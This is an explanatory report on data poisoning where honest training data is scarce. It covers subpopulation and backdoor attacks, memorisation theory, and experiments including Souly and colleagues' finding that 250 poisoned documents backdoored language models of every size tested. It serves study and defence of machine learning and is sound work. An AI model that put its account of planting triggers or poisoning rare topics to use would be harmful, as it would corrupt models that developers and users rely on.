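# Data poisoning where honest training data is scarce

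## What data poisoning is, and why some inputs have little training data

Data poisoning means planting examples in a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker changes only the data, often a tiny part of it, and the model's owner then trains on it with ordinary code, believing it is sound. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers misled a program that writes detection signatures for computer worms.

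A model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. In the simplest case, each training example pairs an input with a label, which is the answer the model should give, such as a photograph with "dog" or an email with "spam". The training program runs a small batch of examples through the model, measures how far the answers are from the labels, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for many batches, so the parameters come to reflect the combined influence of all the examples. The procedure doesn't check where any example came from.

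Language models learn in much the same way, but from text that nobody has labelled. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so the next token serves as the label. Pretraining is the first and by far the largest round of training. A common rule of thumb calls for about 20 tokens per parameter. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) followed it in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, training a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens. NIST cites an estimate of 11 trillion tokens for a model with 520 billion parameters. Developers get that much text by scraping the public web. Post-training then turns the raw model into a useful assistant, using a much smaller set of example answers, human ratings of competing answers, and rewards. Labelled photographs,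 web pages, ratings and rewards are all training signals, since each pushes a model towards some behaviour, and an attacker can tamper with any of them.

Dataset builders often let outsiders supply data, whereas most of computer security tries to keep outsiders away from a system, as Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues observe in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020). An outsider can put corrupted pages on the web for a crawler to collect, or send samples directly to a spam filter or chatbot that learns from its users.

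### What attackers aim at

Poisoning attacks differ most in which inputs they are meant to affect. The crudest, called availability attacks, aim to make the model worse at everything until nobody can use it. In an early example that NIST describes, researchers padded spam messages with long runs of words from legitimate email, and a filter trained on those messages began to flag legitimate email as spam. These attacks are hard to hide because they lower the model's accuracy on ordinary tests.

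A targeted attack changes the model's answer on one or a few inputs that the attacker chose in advance. Goldblum and colleagues give the example of an attack on speech recognition that changes the system's output when one particular person says one particular digit.

Between these lies the subpopulation attack, which Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, introduced. Here the model errs on a naturally occurring group of inputs and works as before on the rest. Their definition uses a filter function F, which equals 1 for inputs inside the group and 0 for all others:

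- target damage = (error rate of the poisoned model) − (error rate of the clean model), over inputs with F = 1
- collateral damage = the same difference, over inputs with F = 0

An attacker wants high target damage and almost no collateral damage. If F selects a single input, the attack is targeted, and if F selects every input, it is general degradation, so the three aims can be ordered by how many inputs F selects. NIST describes a real-world incident close to a subpopulation attack. Someone submitted many similar but not identical samples from one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that pools malware samples, and caused the service to misclassify that family.

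In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) traces backdoors in deep neural networks to an image classifier whose training pictures included stop signs with digitally added stickers. The sticker later made the classifier give the wrong answer. The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate, the share of targeted inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. A well-made backdoor doesn't change the model's behaviour when the trigger is absent, so standard tests can miss it.

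The distinction between backdoor and subpopulation attacks is less clear for language models. Fendley and colleagues point out that an attacker can choose to poison texts that share a concept, such as every text that discusses political issues, and then leave users' inputs unchanged. The planted behaviour appears whenever the subject comes up. One could equally call this a backdoor with the topic as its trigger or a subpopulation attack on a topic.

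### Regions, and two ways of being thin

Jagielski and colleagues define a subpopulation, or group of inputs, as a set of points that lie close to each other under some distance function. The choice of function matters a great deal. Two photographs of the same dog may be far apart if distance is measured by comparing pixels. A neural network, though, passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a new list of numbers, and in the later layers pictures that are alike in ways that matter to the task tend to get similar lists.

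An experiment in the same paper shows that poisoning does more damage to a group of inputs that are close by this internal distance than to a group with similar raw pixels. The researchers took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, sorted the pictures into clusters, and attacked individual clusters by adding pictures with a wrong label. The error rate in the five worst-hit clusters rose by an average of about 19 percentage points when they formed the clusters from raw pixels, and about 33 points when they formed them from the network's fourth layer. A region is therefore a set of inputs that the model treats as similar, such as one topic, one group of images, or all prompts that contain a given string. An attack on a single target can also work through its region. Goldblum and colleagues describe one family of attacks in which the attacker tries to fill the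 space around the target with examples of the desired class, hoping that the model will assign the whole neighbourhood to that class.

A region of the input space is thin when the training set has few or no honest examples of it, meaning examples that the attacker did not supply. Some regions are thin because few people have written about the subject, such as a rare disease, a village, an obscure software library or a small language. Others have no examples at all until the attacker adds some, as when the trigger is a string that nobody else has ever typed.

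In a naturally thin region, the few honest examples work against the poisoned ones, but ordinary users' questions can fall in the region, so the attack reaches them without further effort from the attacker. A trigger region has no honest examples to counter the poison, but the attack only takes effect if someone deliberately puts the trigger into the input.

### Poison rate and local share

Let N be the number of examples in the whole training set. For one region, let h be the number of honest examples and m the number of poisoned ones. The poison rate is m/N. The local share is m/(m + h), the fraction of the region's training examples that are poisoned.

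An attacker who can place 100 examples in a training set of one billion could put them all on a common topic or all on a rare one.

| | Common topic | Rare topic |
|---|---|---|
| All examples, N | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| Honest examples in the region, h | 1,000,000 | 20 |
| Poisoned examples, m | 100 | 100 |
| Poison rate, m/N | 0.00001% | 0.00001% |
| Local share, m/(m + h) | about 0.01% | about 83% |

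The poison rate is the same for both attacks, so it can't be used to predict which one might succeed. To reach a local share of 83% on the common topic, the attacker would need five million poisoned examples. If the developer doubles the training set with honest text about other things, the poison rate halves, but the rare topic's local share stays at 83%. New honest examples lower that share only if they are about the rare topic; 80 more would bring it to 50%. For an unused trigger string, h is zero, so the local share is 100% from the first poisoned example.

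Jagielski and colleagues measured their attacks on this local scale. Their α is the ratio of poisoned points to the size of the group, which is m/h in the notation above, so the local share is α/(1 + α). Their main settings, α = 0.5, 1 and 2, give local shares of about 33%, 50% and 67%.

The local share is a count and should not be read as a forecast. It gives every example the same weight, although some affect a model much more than others. It also depends on knowing where the region ends, which is uncertain in real data.

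### How thin real data is

The best measurements come from images. In *Nightshade*, a 2023 paper on an attack against image generators, Shan, Ding and colleagues examined LAION-Aesthetic, an open collection of 600 million captioned pictures that developers use to train such systems. They treated every noun in the captions as a concept and counted how often each one appears. Over 92% of the concepts each appeared in less than 0.04% of the pictures, or under 240,000. Ten words that users of the image generator Midjourney often put in their prompts were also rare, averaging 0.07%, with "night" at 0.22% and "alien" at 0.0087%, or roughly 52,000 pictures.

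Counting single words understates how much data a model has to learn from, since a picture captioned "puppy" also bears on "dog". Shan and colleagues therefore made a second count, using a text encoder, a network that places words with related meanings near each other, to pool every concept with its neighbours within a fixed distance. Even then, more than 92% of concepts were each linked to less than 0.2% of the pictures. But pooling affected some words much more than others. "Neon" rose from 0.024% to 0.93%, while "alien" rose only from 0.0087% to 0.012%, so the gap between them grew from less than threefold to almost eightyfold. So h depends heavily on a concept's neighbours, and a rare word with many close neighbours may be better protected than its own count suggests.

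The paper puts the number of training samples per concept "on the order of thousands", which is too low for the popular words in its own table. For example, 100 poisoned pictures of aliens added to 52,000 honest ones make up only about 0.2% of the pictures for that concept, far from a majority. The poisoned share should still be measured against the samples for the targeted concept. The measurements show that for the great majority of concepts, this number is at least 2,500 times smaller than the whole dataset, and it is smaller still for the most obscure ones.

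Some languages have little training text. *Lost in Translation* (2023), a study of language models outside English, reports that this text also tends to be of poor quality. Text in smaller languages is more often machine-translated or scanned from images, and for many of the smallest, the automatic language label is wrong around 95% of the time. The clean text tends to come from a few sources, such as Wikipedia, the Bible and parliamentary proceedings. This makes a language's training data vulnerable to whoever contributes most to one of those sources.

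Scots, a close relative of English spoken in Scotland, shows how far that can go without malice. According to the Scots Language Centre's *The Big Wiki Rewrite* (2020), a twelve-year-old in the United States who did not speak Scots began writing articles for the Scots edition of Wikipedia around 2008, and had produced some 20,000 of them by 2018. The writer was enthusiastic about the language, but the articles were mostly English with odd spellings and English grammar. Some Scots speakers had complained for years that something was wrong, but the matter came to a head only in August 2020, after a post on Reddit.

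By then the text had already gone into a model. *A Survey of Corpora for Germanic Low-Resource Languages and Dialects* (Blaschke, Schütze and Plank, 2023) reports that the teenager created or edited half of the edition's articles, and notes that Scots is among the languages of Multilingual BERT, a Google language model trained on Wikipedia. *ParaNames* (2022), which describes a multilingual collection of names, reports that the flawed material was used to train that model. Neither paper measures how this affected the model's Scots. The teenager supplied about half of the language's main source without planning to influence anything, and the correction had to wait for the few people who could recognize the errors.

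### The older percentage view

For a long time researchers described an attacker's strength as a percentage of the whole training set, and the percentages were large. In 2020 Jagielski and colleagues wrote that availability and backdoor attacks typically needed to poison 10% or 20% of the data. Three years later Shan and colleagues reported that, in existing work on classifiers, backdoors took over 5% and general degradation took 20%. They also cited a backdoor attack on an image generator that poisoned half of the data. To poison even 1% of a collection of hundreds of millions of pictures, an attacker would have to poison millions of them.

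On this view, larger models seemed harder to poison, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to control the same percentage of it. Souly and colleagues cite work from 2024 that still assumed an attacker controlled 0.1% of the pretraining data. For their own 13-billion-parameter model, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length they used for poison. For the 11-trillion-token training run in NIST's example, it would be more than six million such documents.

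The assumption that an attacker must poison a certain percentage of the whole training set is still fairly sound for general degradation, because an attacker who wants to make the model worse at everything has to compete with all the honest data. It fails for narrower aims. NIST now describes the poison needed for a subpopulation attack as proportional to the size of the subpopulation. For backdoors, Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that the same 250 poisoned documents worked on models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

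## How a few examples decide a model's behaviour on a rare group of inputs

Neural networks typically fit even the odd or mislabelled examples in their training data. On the textbook account of machine learning, a good learner, meaning a training procedure together with the kind of model it trains, picks up broad patterns and leaves such examples unfitted, because fitting every exception makes the model more complicated without improving its answers on new inputs. A model trained on a billion examples should then ignore a hundred that disagree with the rest. In practice, neural networks typically reproduce the labels of 95% to 100% of their training examples, even on tasks where they get only 50% to 80% of new inputs right. They can fit more than 90% of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, even when all the labels are random.

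### Why accurate models memorise rare examples

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proposed that models must memorize some training examples to be accurate. Every class of data is a mixture of smaller groups. Pictures of birds, for example, include many species, some photographed close up, some in foliage and some against the sky. A few of these groups are common and many are rare, a pattern statisticians call a long tail. A training set will therefore contain only one example of some groups.

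A singleton of this kind may come from a group that makes up about 1/n of all data. New members of that group will keep appearing, and memorising the singleton's label helps the model classify them. The singleton may instead come from a group so rare that no other member is likely to appear, in which case memorising its label has no benefit. One example isn't enough to distinguish the two cases, so a learner has to memorise both kinds of singleton to benefit from the useful ones.

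Feldman's definition of memorisation compares two models, one trained on the whole set S and one trained on S without example i:

mem(i) = Pr[model trained on S gives x_i the label y_i] − Pr[model trained without example i gives x_i the label y_i]

A value near 1 means that the model gets this example right only because it was in the training set. The main theorem then puts a price on refusing to memorise:

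expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons the model gets wrong)

τ₁ = E[p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here p is the frequency of a group drawn at random, and τ₁ is the average true frequency of a group that has appeared exactly once in n draws. Feldman computed τ₁ for 50,000 examples from 50,000 possible groups, where the i-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are singletons, meaning the only example from their group, and each one that the model fails to fit adds at least 0.47/n to its error. With ten equally common classes, a learner that does not fit the singletons has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible learner, which is about 15%. This extra error almost vanishes if no groups have a frequency near 1/n, so the argument depends on the tail containing such groups.

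Feldman's treatment of mislabelled examples applies almost unchanged to poisoning, although Feldman wasn't writing about attackers. If a mislabelled example belongs to a group with many others, the others reveal the right label, so memorising the wrong one is unnecessary and can do harm. If it is the only example in its group, no other example contradicts it, and the best policy is still to memorise its label, provided that the label on such a lone example is more likely to be right than any other label. This assumption is sensible for ordinary data, where errors are fairly uncommon. An attacker who plants examples in a region with little data breaks the assumption, and the data may not show that this has happened.

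Memorising one label would do little harm if it changed the model's answer only on that input. Feldman's theory also requires coupling, which means that the model's prediction on one member of a group must correlate with its predictions on the other members. This clearly holds for a nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example. Feldman proved it for some linear models and thought it likely for neural networks, whose last layers resemble both nearest-neighbour rules and linear models. Coupling makes it useful to memorise honest rare examples, but it also spreads the effect of a poisoned example to the rest of its group.

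Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of ImageNet, because retraining once with each example left out would have taken millions of runs. For each picture, they then compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it. For about 32% of the pictures, having the picture in the training set raised the chance of classifying it correctly by at least 30 percentage points. Removing all of these pictures lowered accuracy on new images by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of pictures at random.

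They then looked for training pictures that affected the model's answers on test pictures. For 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set, including a particular memorised training picture raised the chance of a correct answer by at least 15 percentage points. In 1,298 of these cases only one training picture had such an effect, and it usually looked like the test picture. Single examples can therefore change a modern network's answers on related inputs, though only for a small share of inputs at this threshold. Memorisation mattered much less on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with little variety and many examples per class. The experiment removed honest pictures and added no false ones, so it shows how much one example can matter, but not how often an attacker could exploit this.

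Later work has mostly built on this account. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples also helps a model handle new combinations of features. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) is more cautious about a related set of proofs, because it is unclear how closely their settings resemble typical datasets.

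Developers can suppress memorisation with differentially private training, which limits how much any single example can change the model. This lowers accuracy, and the loss tends to be larger for groups with less data. In results that Feldman cites, networks trained this way correctly identified 82.7% of photographed house numbers, compared with 92.8% for the same networks trained without the limit.

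### Spare capacity where there is no honest data

Feldman's argument does not cover backdoor triggers, because memorising inputs that never occur naturally does not improve accuracy on honest data. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, showed that a backdoor needs only spare capacity in the model.

Suppose every input is a pair of numbers (a, b). In all natural data, b is 0, a lies between −10 and 10, and the correct label is the sign of a. A linear classifier computes a + w·b and reports the sign of the result. Because b is always 0, honest data don't constrain w, however many examples there are. An attacker adds examples with b = 1 and positive values of a, all labelled "negative". A setting such as w = −11 fits both these and the honest data perfectly. With this setting, changing b to 1 makes the classifier label any positive input negative, while it still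 labels every natural input correctly.

Manoj and Blum define the memorization capacity of a learning problem to measure how freely a model can label unusual inputs while still classifying natural data correctly. It is the largest number k of separate sets of inputs such that, for any assignment of one label to each set, the model can represent a function that gives those labels and agrees with the correct classifier on natural data with probability 1. For linear classifiers with d input dimensions, when natural data occupy only s of them, the capacity is at least d − s. If d exceeds s by enough, a random direction will work as a trigger with high probability, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the natural data look like.

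They proved that a capacity of at least 1, counted over the inputs that a permitted trigger can produce, is both necessary and sufficient for a backdoor under their assumptions. A capacity of k allows k different backdoors at once. A sufficient number of poisoned examples is of the order of

(V + log(1/δ)) / ε

where ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail and δ is the chance that the whole attack fails. V is the VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility: the largest number of points to which the model can attach every possible combination of labels. The number of honest examples does not appear in the formula. As honest data grow, the poison rate can shrink towards zero and the attack still works.

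If the natural data fill a solid convex shape and the classifier is a flat boundary through the origin, the capacity is zero and no backdoor is possible. But covering the whole input space with honest data isn't always enough to prevent one. For example, suppose the classifier is a function on the interval from 0 to 1 that switches between two labels. If the true function switches s times and the model can switch up to d times, the capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down, because two spare switches are enough to give an isolated point the wrong label.

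These results explain why a backdoor can depend on the number of poisoned examples rather than their percentage, but they don't predict that number for a real network. V generally grows with the number of parameters, so for a large language model the formula gives far more than the 250 documents that were enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The proofs also assume two classes, honest data with no labelling errors, and a learner that accepts any function that fits the training set. Manoj and Blum show that a linear learner restricted to wide-margin boundaries can fail to fit the poisoned data, which would reveal the attack.

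### How many poisoned examples suffice for a small group

A naturally rare group lies between these cases because it has a few honest examples that the attacker has to outweigh. Jagielski and colleagues proved how many poisoned examples this takes for a simplified learner based on Feldman's model.

The data come from k non-overlapping groups. The learner can identify which group an input belongs to, and it gives a single answer for each group. It is locally dependent if its answer for a group depends only on the labels of the training examples in that group. If there are two possible labels and such a learner minimises training errors, its answer for each group is the majority label in that group.

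Their Theorem 7.1 has two parts. Let D be any training set of n examples from these groups, let A be a learner of this kind, and let D_p be the set of poisoned examples.

- There is a D_p with at most n/k examples for which Pr[A(D ∪ D_p) = A(D)] < 1/2. In words, the attack changes the classifier more often than not.
- If the smallest group has weight α, meaning that it makes up a fraction α of the data on average, an attack of fewer than 2αn examples suffices with probability at least 1 − exp(−αn/2).

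Here α means a group's weight, although the same paper also uses it for m/h, the ratio of poisoned to honest examples.

The proof of the first part uses the smallest group. If n examples are spread over k groups, this group has at most n/k of them. The attacker copies every example in it and gives each copy the opposite label. The group then contains two equally large sets of examples with opposite labels, and the data doesn't show which set is the original. A locally dependent learner cannot use examples from outside the group to choose between them. The copies produce only a tie, which one more poisoned example would break.

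For the second part, the smallest group has αn examples on average, and a standard inequality about random counts, the Chernoff bound, makes it very unlikely that the actual number is more than twice that. (The usual form of the inequality has αn/3 in the exponent where the paper has αn/2, which makes little difference except for tiny groups.)

With n = 50,000 and k = 100, at least one group has 500 examples or fewer, so 500 poisoned examples are enough. They add 1% to the training set but make up at least half of the examples in that group. If the groups differ in size and the smallest has a weight of 0.1%, its expected number of examples is 50, and fewer than 100 poisoned examples, under 0.2% of the training set, are almost certainly enough. When all the groups are equally common, the second bound gives 1,000, so the first bound of 500 is better.

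If n and k both grow tenfold, as happens when a larger crawl brings in new subjects along with more text, n/k remains 500.

Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Giants*, extended the result from the smallest group to every group, using an attack proportional in size to the group. They also allowed for learners that are only partly local, with a parameter δ that bounds how far the predictions on one training example can differ from the predictions over its whole group. Their theorem covers the fully local case, δ = 0, but they expect learners with a small δ to be vulnerable for the same reason.

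Jagielski and colleagues note that the theorem may not describe practice, because real learners may not make one decision per group. In their experiments, some groups were hard to attack, and no group fell to zero accuracy even with twice as many poisoned examples as honest ones. They also note that the theorem covers only automatic defences. People could detect a collapse in accuracy on one group by using a varied, carefully labelled test set, though they would have to know which groups to include.

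### The first subpopulation attacks

The same researchers measured how closely real models match the theory. Their attacker could add examples to the training set but could not see the rest of it or the finished model. The attacker had a separate collection of similar data and, in most experiments, also knew the design of the victim's model.

The researchers chose target groups in two ways. One used annotations, such as combinations of age and race. The other used 100 clusters formed from a stand-in model's internal representations, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment described earlier. The poison consisted of ordinary members of the chosen group, all given the same wrong label. The researchers then measured the damage on group members that neither the attacker nor the model had seen.

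The experiments used CIFAR-10 and three other standard datasets. The task is to classify faces by gender in UTKFace, to classify film reviews as positive or negative in IMDB, and to predict from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000 in UCI Adult. The table gives results for attacks on clusters, averaged over the five hardest-hit groups in each case. Damage is in percentage points.

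| Data and model | Average group size | Target damage, m/h = 1 | Target damage, m/h = 2 | Collateral damage, m/h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small | 121 | 32.7 | 48.0 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, large | 181 | 61.6 | 62.7 | 1.3 |
| UTKFace, small | 48 | 13.2 | 33.5 | 0.3 |
| UTKFace, large | 38 | 38.5 | 43.2 | 2.9 |
| IMDB, small | 171 | 2.9 | 6.1 | −0.3 |
| IMDB, large | 136 | 12.9 | 30.3 | 0.5 |
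| UCI Adult | 45 | 34.3 | 36.7 | 1.4 |

Individual groups fared worse. One group in the large CIFAR-10 model lost 74 points to 144 mislabelled pictures, under 0.6% of the 25,000 in the training set. (The paper's introduction gives 126 pictures for what seems to be the same result.) On UTKFace, 29 mislabelled faces among 7,000 honest ones raised the error on one group by 50 points. One group of film reviews lost 51 points when there were about 129 honest reviews and twice as many poisoned ones. The worst loss on UCI Adult was 67 points. The text gives 48 poisoned records for that attack, but 48 is also the size of the group, and a ratio of two to one would imply about 97.

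These are the worst of many groups, picked after the results were known, so chance may have made the damage look larger. They show what an attacker who can choose a vulnerable group might achieve, but the typical group would suffer less.

Groups chosen by annotation were usually harder to damage, but the attacks on them harmed recognisable groups of people. With two poisoned records for each honest one, accuracy on Black women with a high-school education fell from 91.4% to 76.7% on UCI Adult. On UTKFace, accuracy on Latino and Middle Eastern people over 60 fell from 100% to 60%, although the model was given only pixels, not anyone's age or race.

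The attacks on clusters depended on matching how the model grouped inputs. When the researchers formed the CIFAR-10 clusters with a different network from the one under attack, the target damage to the five worst-hit groups fell from about 62 points to about 16. Choosing targets from one cluster also made it easier to attack a fixed list of pictures. An existing targeted attack with a budget of 500 poisoned pictures succeeded on 13.4% of the targets when all 30 came from one cluster, and on 7.2% when the researchers drew 30 at random from one class.

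The damage depended on the content of the poison as well as the amount. On a sample of ten UTKFace groups, plain mislabelling at m/h = 1, a local share of 50%, caused 8.4 points of damage in the small model. The same number of examples caused 38.6 points when their pixels were tuned to have the greatest effect on the model. Of the two tuning methods, the one that needed less compute did not increase the damage to the large model, and the stronger one took too long to run on it.

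The attacks did more damage to large models in nearly every comparison, but the difference between "small" and "large" varied by dataset. On UTKFace and IMDB, both models were the same network, and the researchers retrained more of it for the large version. For UTKFace, they retrained only the last layer, about 8,000 parameters, for the small version and all 134 million parameters for the large one. On CIFAR-10, the two models also had different designs, and only the large one was pretrained on ImageNet. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that larger models draw boundaries specific to each group, which would make them more like the theorem's locally dependent learner. Existing detection methods stopped some of these attacks and missed others.

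### Why a group's size does not settle the matter

If models were fully local, the number of poisoned examples needed would rise with the number of honest ones in the group. In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) tested whether a group's size predicts how difficult it is to poison. They used a linear support vector machine, a simple model that separates two classes with one flat boundary. They defined difficulty as the number of poisoned points needed to make the model misclassify half of the group, divided by the size of the clean training set.

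Researchers attacked more than 12,000 groups in artificial two-dimensional datasets and 2,736 in UCI Adult. Where the two classes overlapped heavily, almost every group was easy to attack. Where the classes were well separated, the difficulty varied widely, and four groups from one dataset needed poison equal to between 5% and 36% of the clean data. Neither a group's size nor the clean model's accuracy on it correlated strongly with how hard it was to attack.

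A group's vulnerability did correlate with how much an attack on it would affect other inputs. For each group, the researchers looked for a model that misclassified at least half of the group while fitting the honest data as well as possible. They then compared its loss, the quantity that training minimises, with that of the clean model. If the gap is small, the boundary can move past the group without disturbing other inputs, and a few poisoned points will move it. If the group sits among honest examples that the same shift would misclassify, those examples hold the boundary in place.

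Two groups of clerical workers in UCI Adult show how hard it is to guess from a group's description how much poison an attack needs. Both groups consisted of women with incomes of at most $50,000. They were similar in size, and the clean model classified both perfectly. The only difference was that the census listed one group as "unmarried" and the other as "not in family". Attacking the first took poison equal to 2% of the training set, or about 310 records, while attacking the second took 7%, or about 1,100. Groups tended to be easier to attack when many otherwise similar people had high incomes, but even groups alike in this respect varied a good deal.

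The linear models in these experiments had far fewer parameters than training examples, so their flat boundary could rarely isolate one group without affecting others. With enough parameters, even a linear model can be locally dependent. Gupta and colleagues compared rigid and flexible models on an artificial two-dimensional dataset, using the same attack on one cluster of points. The linear model's boundary hardly moved because nearby clusters with correct labels held it in place. A network with two layers of 300 units bent its boundary around the poisoned cluster.

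They then ran 1,626 attacks on real data, flipping the labels of existing examples in groups defined by annotation. Besides UCI Adult, they used CivilComments, a set of internet comments sorted into toxic and harmless, and CelebA, photographs of celebrities sorted by gender. With two poisoned examples for each honest one, the largest model suffered 89% more target damage than the smallest on UCI Adult, 45% more on CivilComments and 22% more on CelebA. With equal numbers of poisoned and honest examples, the difference on CelebA disappeared. On 21 of the 32 comment groups, the largest language model ended up less accurate after poisoning than the smallest, so the larger models' greater damage did not come only from starting out more accurate.

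Model size mattered most for medium-sized groups. For a group of 314 harmless comments that mention Buddhists, the damage was 2 points in the smallest model and 82 in a larger one. For the largest groups, model size made almost no difference, because the poisoned examples were a substantial part of the training set and changed the behaviour of even the smaller models.

The smallest groups lost only 4 points on average on CivilComments and 9 on CelebA, which seems to count against the idea that rare groups are the easiest targets. Gupta and colleagues conclude that poisoning small annotated groups is infeasible, because the model does not extend the planted behaviour to the rest of the group. A likely reason is that a few dozen comments that people label as one group may not be close together in the model's representation. The model may instead sort them by tone or topic, which would place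 them near many honest examples from outside the group. Damage on CIFAR-10 fell when the clusters came from the wrong network, which fits this explanation.

These experiments compare groups at the same ratio of poisoned to honest examples, so a small group receives few poisoned examples. But an attacker may have a fixed number of poisoned examples to use on a group of any size. If that number is 300, they make up 9% of the training data for a group with 3,000 honest examples and 91% for a group with 30. The smaller group then has ten poisoned examples for each honest one. The attacks on UCI Adult and CivilComments used at most two per honest example, and those on CelebA at most four. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the case in which a rare group is most exposed.

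All of these measurements date from 2020 to 2024 and concern classifiers with at most about 134 million parameters, far smaller than current language models. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* that they could sort individual test examples into easy and hard targets using only information from a clean model, such as how its predictions developed during training. A developer could in principle use such a method to look for weak spots before an attack. There is less evidence about whole groups of inputs in web-scale text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) suggests that an attacker may find it easier to saturate the available text in a smaller language, but does not measure this.

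## Why honest data outvotes an attacker on common topics

Training combines the influence of many examples, so the effect of poisoned examples on a topic depends on how many honest ones there are. If all the honest examples in a region are labeled correctly, poisoned examples change the answer of the majority-vote learner described earlier only if they outnumber the honest ones. An attacker therefore needs more than a million poisoned examples on a topic with a million honest ones, but only 21 on a topic with 20.

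Honest examples rarely agree completely, and disagreement weakens their vote. Suppose there are two possible labels and a fraction e of the honest examples already have the wrong one. The right label then has (1 − e)h votes and the wrong one has eh + m, so the attacker wins when

m > (1 − 2e)h

With 10% of the honest labels wrong, the attacker needs just over 0.8h poisoned examples. With 40% wrong, 0.2h is enough.

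### Means and medians

A learner that estimates a number has to combine its examples in some other way, and its choice of method affects how far poisoned values can shift the estimate. Suppose the nearby honest values are the whole numbers from 1 to 9. Their mean is 5, and so is their median, the middle value. A single poisoned value of 1,000 raises the mean to 104.5 but the median only to 5.5. With eight poisoned values of 1,000, the median is 9, still an honest value, but with ten it is 1,000.

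If the honest values have mean μ and every poisoned value is v, then

shift of the mean = m/(m + h) × (v − μ)

Poison shifts the mean by its local share multiplied by the distance between the poisoned and honest values, so a mean protects well only if something limits that distance. The median doesn't need such a limit. When all the poison lies at one end and its local share is 10%, the median moves from the 50th to about the 56th percentile of the honest values. At 40% it moves to about the 83rd, and it fails completely only when the share is near one half.

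Each step of training a neural network averages the parameter changes computed from the examples in a batch, so an example's influence depends on the size and direction of its change. A minority of examples can therefore outweigh the majority if their changes are larger or point more consistently in one direction.

### A small share of everything can be a large share of one group

Honest examples protect only the region they belong to. Let α be the poison rate, and suppose the attacker puts all the poison into a group that makes up a fraction P of the honest data. The local share is then

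α / (α + P(1 − α))

which is close to α/P when α is much smaller than P. For a poison rate of 0.1%:

| Group's share of honest data, P | α/P | Exact local share |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 10% | 9.1% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 50% |

Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, proved that no learning procedure can avoid this magnification in general. Their attacker may replace each training example with probability α, and knows the data and the learning procedure. They measured harm as unfairness, the difference between two groups in how often the classifier outputs "yes".

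They showed that for any learner there are problems on which, with probability at least one half, the attacker leaves the learner with a classifier that has the best overall accuracy available but is less fair than an equally accurate alternative. The gap in unfairness is at least α/(2P), capped at 1, where P is the smaller group's share of the population. At α = 1%, this minimum gap is 1 percentage point if the groups are equal in size, 5 points if the smaller group is 10% of the population, and 50 points if it is 1%. An ordinary accuracy test would not detect the added unfairness.

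In a related theorem, the attacker also lowers overall accuracy, but the loss of accuracy and the unfairness scale differently. With α = 1% and a group of 10%, overall accuracy falls by about 1 point while unfairness rises by at least 5.6 points. The proof constructs two populations that differ only on two rare kinds of input, for which their correct answers are reversed. The attacker adds enough examples from the opposite population to make the two training sets statistically identical, so no learner can tell which population is real. Jagielski and colleagues created the same kind of tie by copying a group's examples with the labels reversed.

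Collecting more data does not break the tie, because α is a fixed percentage of the data, so the poison grows along with the honest data. An attacker with a fixed number of examples would have less influence as the group's honest data grew.

Konstantinov and Lampert also proved that, for two natural kinds of learner that take both accuracy and fairness into account, the harm stays within a constant multiple of these limits once there is enough data. A large group is therefore well protected against a small α, at least by this measure. The lower limits come from specially constructed problems, so they describe the worst case, and many real problems will be easier to defend.

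In an experiment on an image generator, poisoning 5% of the training set, all on one subject, worked about as well for that subject as poisoning the whole set did across all subjects. In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) further trained an existing generator, SDXL, on pictures into which they had blended a logo. When they spread the logo over pictures of all kinds, it appeared in 10.5% of outputs with a quarter of the training pictures poisoned, and in 45% with all of them poisoned. When they put it only on pictures of backpacks, poisoning 5% of the training set produced the logo in 48.5% of outputs. They do not give the number of honest backpack pictures, so the share of backpack pictures that were poisoned is unknown.

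### Mislabelled pictures against 2,260 honest ones

Shan and colleagues measured how rare most concepts are in image collections and how much poisoned data it takes to overcome the honest pictures of a concept. They attacked diffusion models, which generate a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, guided by the user's text. The crude version of the attack paired captions about one concept, such as dogs, with pictures of another, such as cats.

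They first trained a model from scratch on a million captioned pictures. They attacked 121 concepts: 91 everyday objects and 30 art styles. On average, 2,260 honest pictures in the training set were related to each concept.

| Poisoned pictures | Poison rate | Local share | Success (automatic classifier) | Success (human raters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05% | 18% | 77% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 31% | 92% | 98% |

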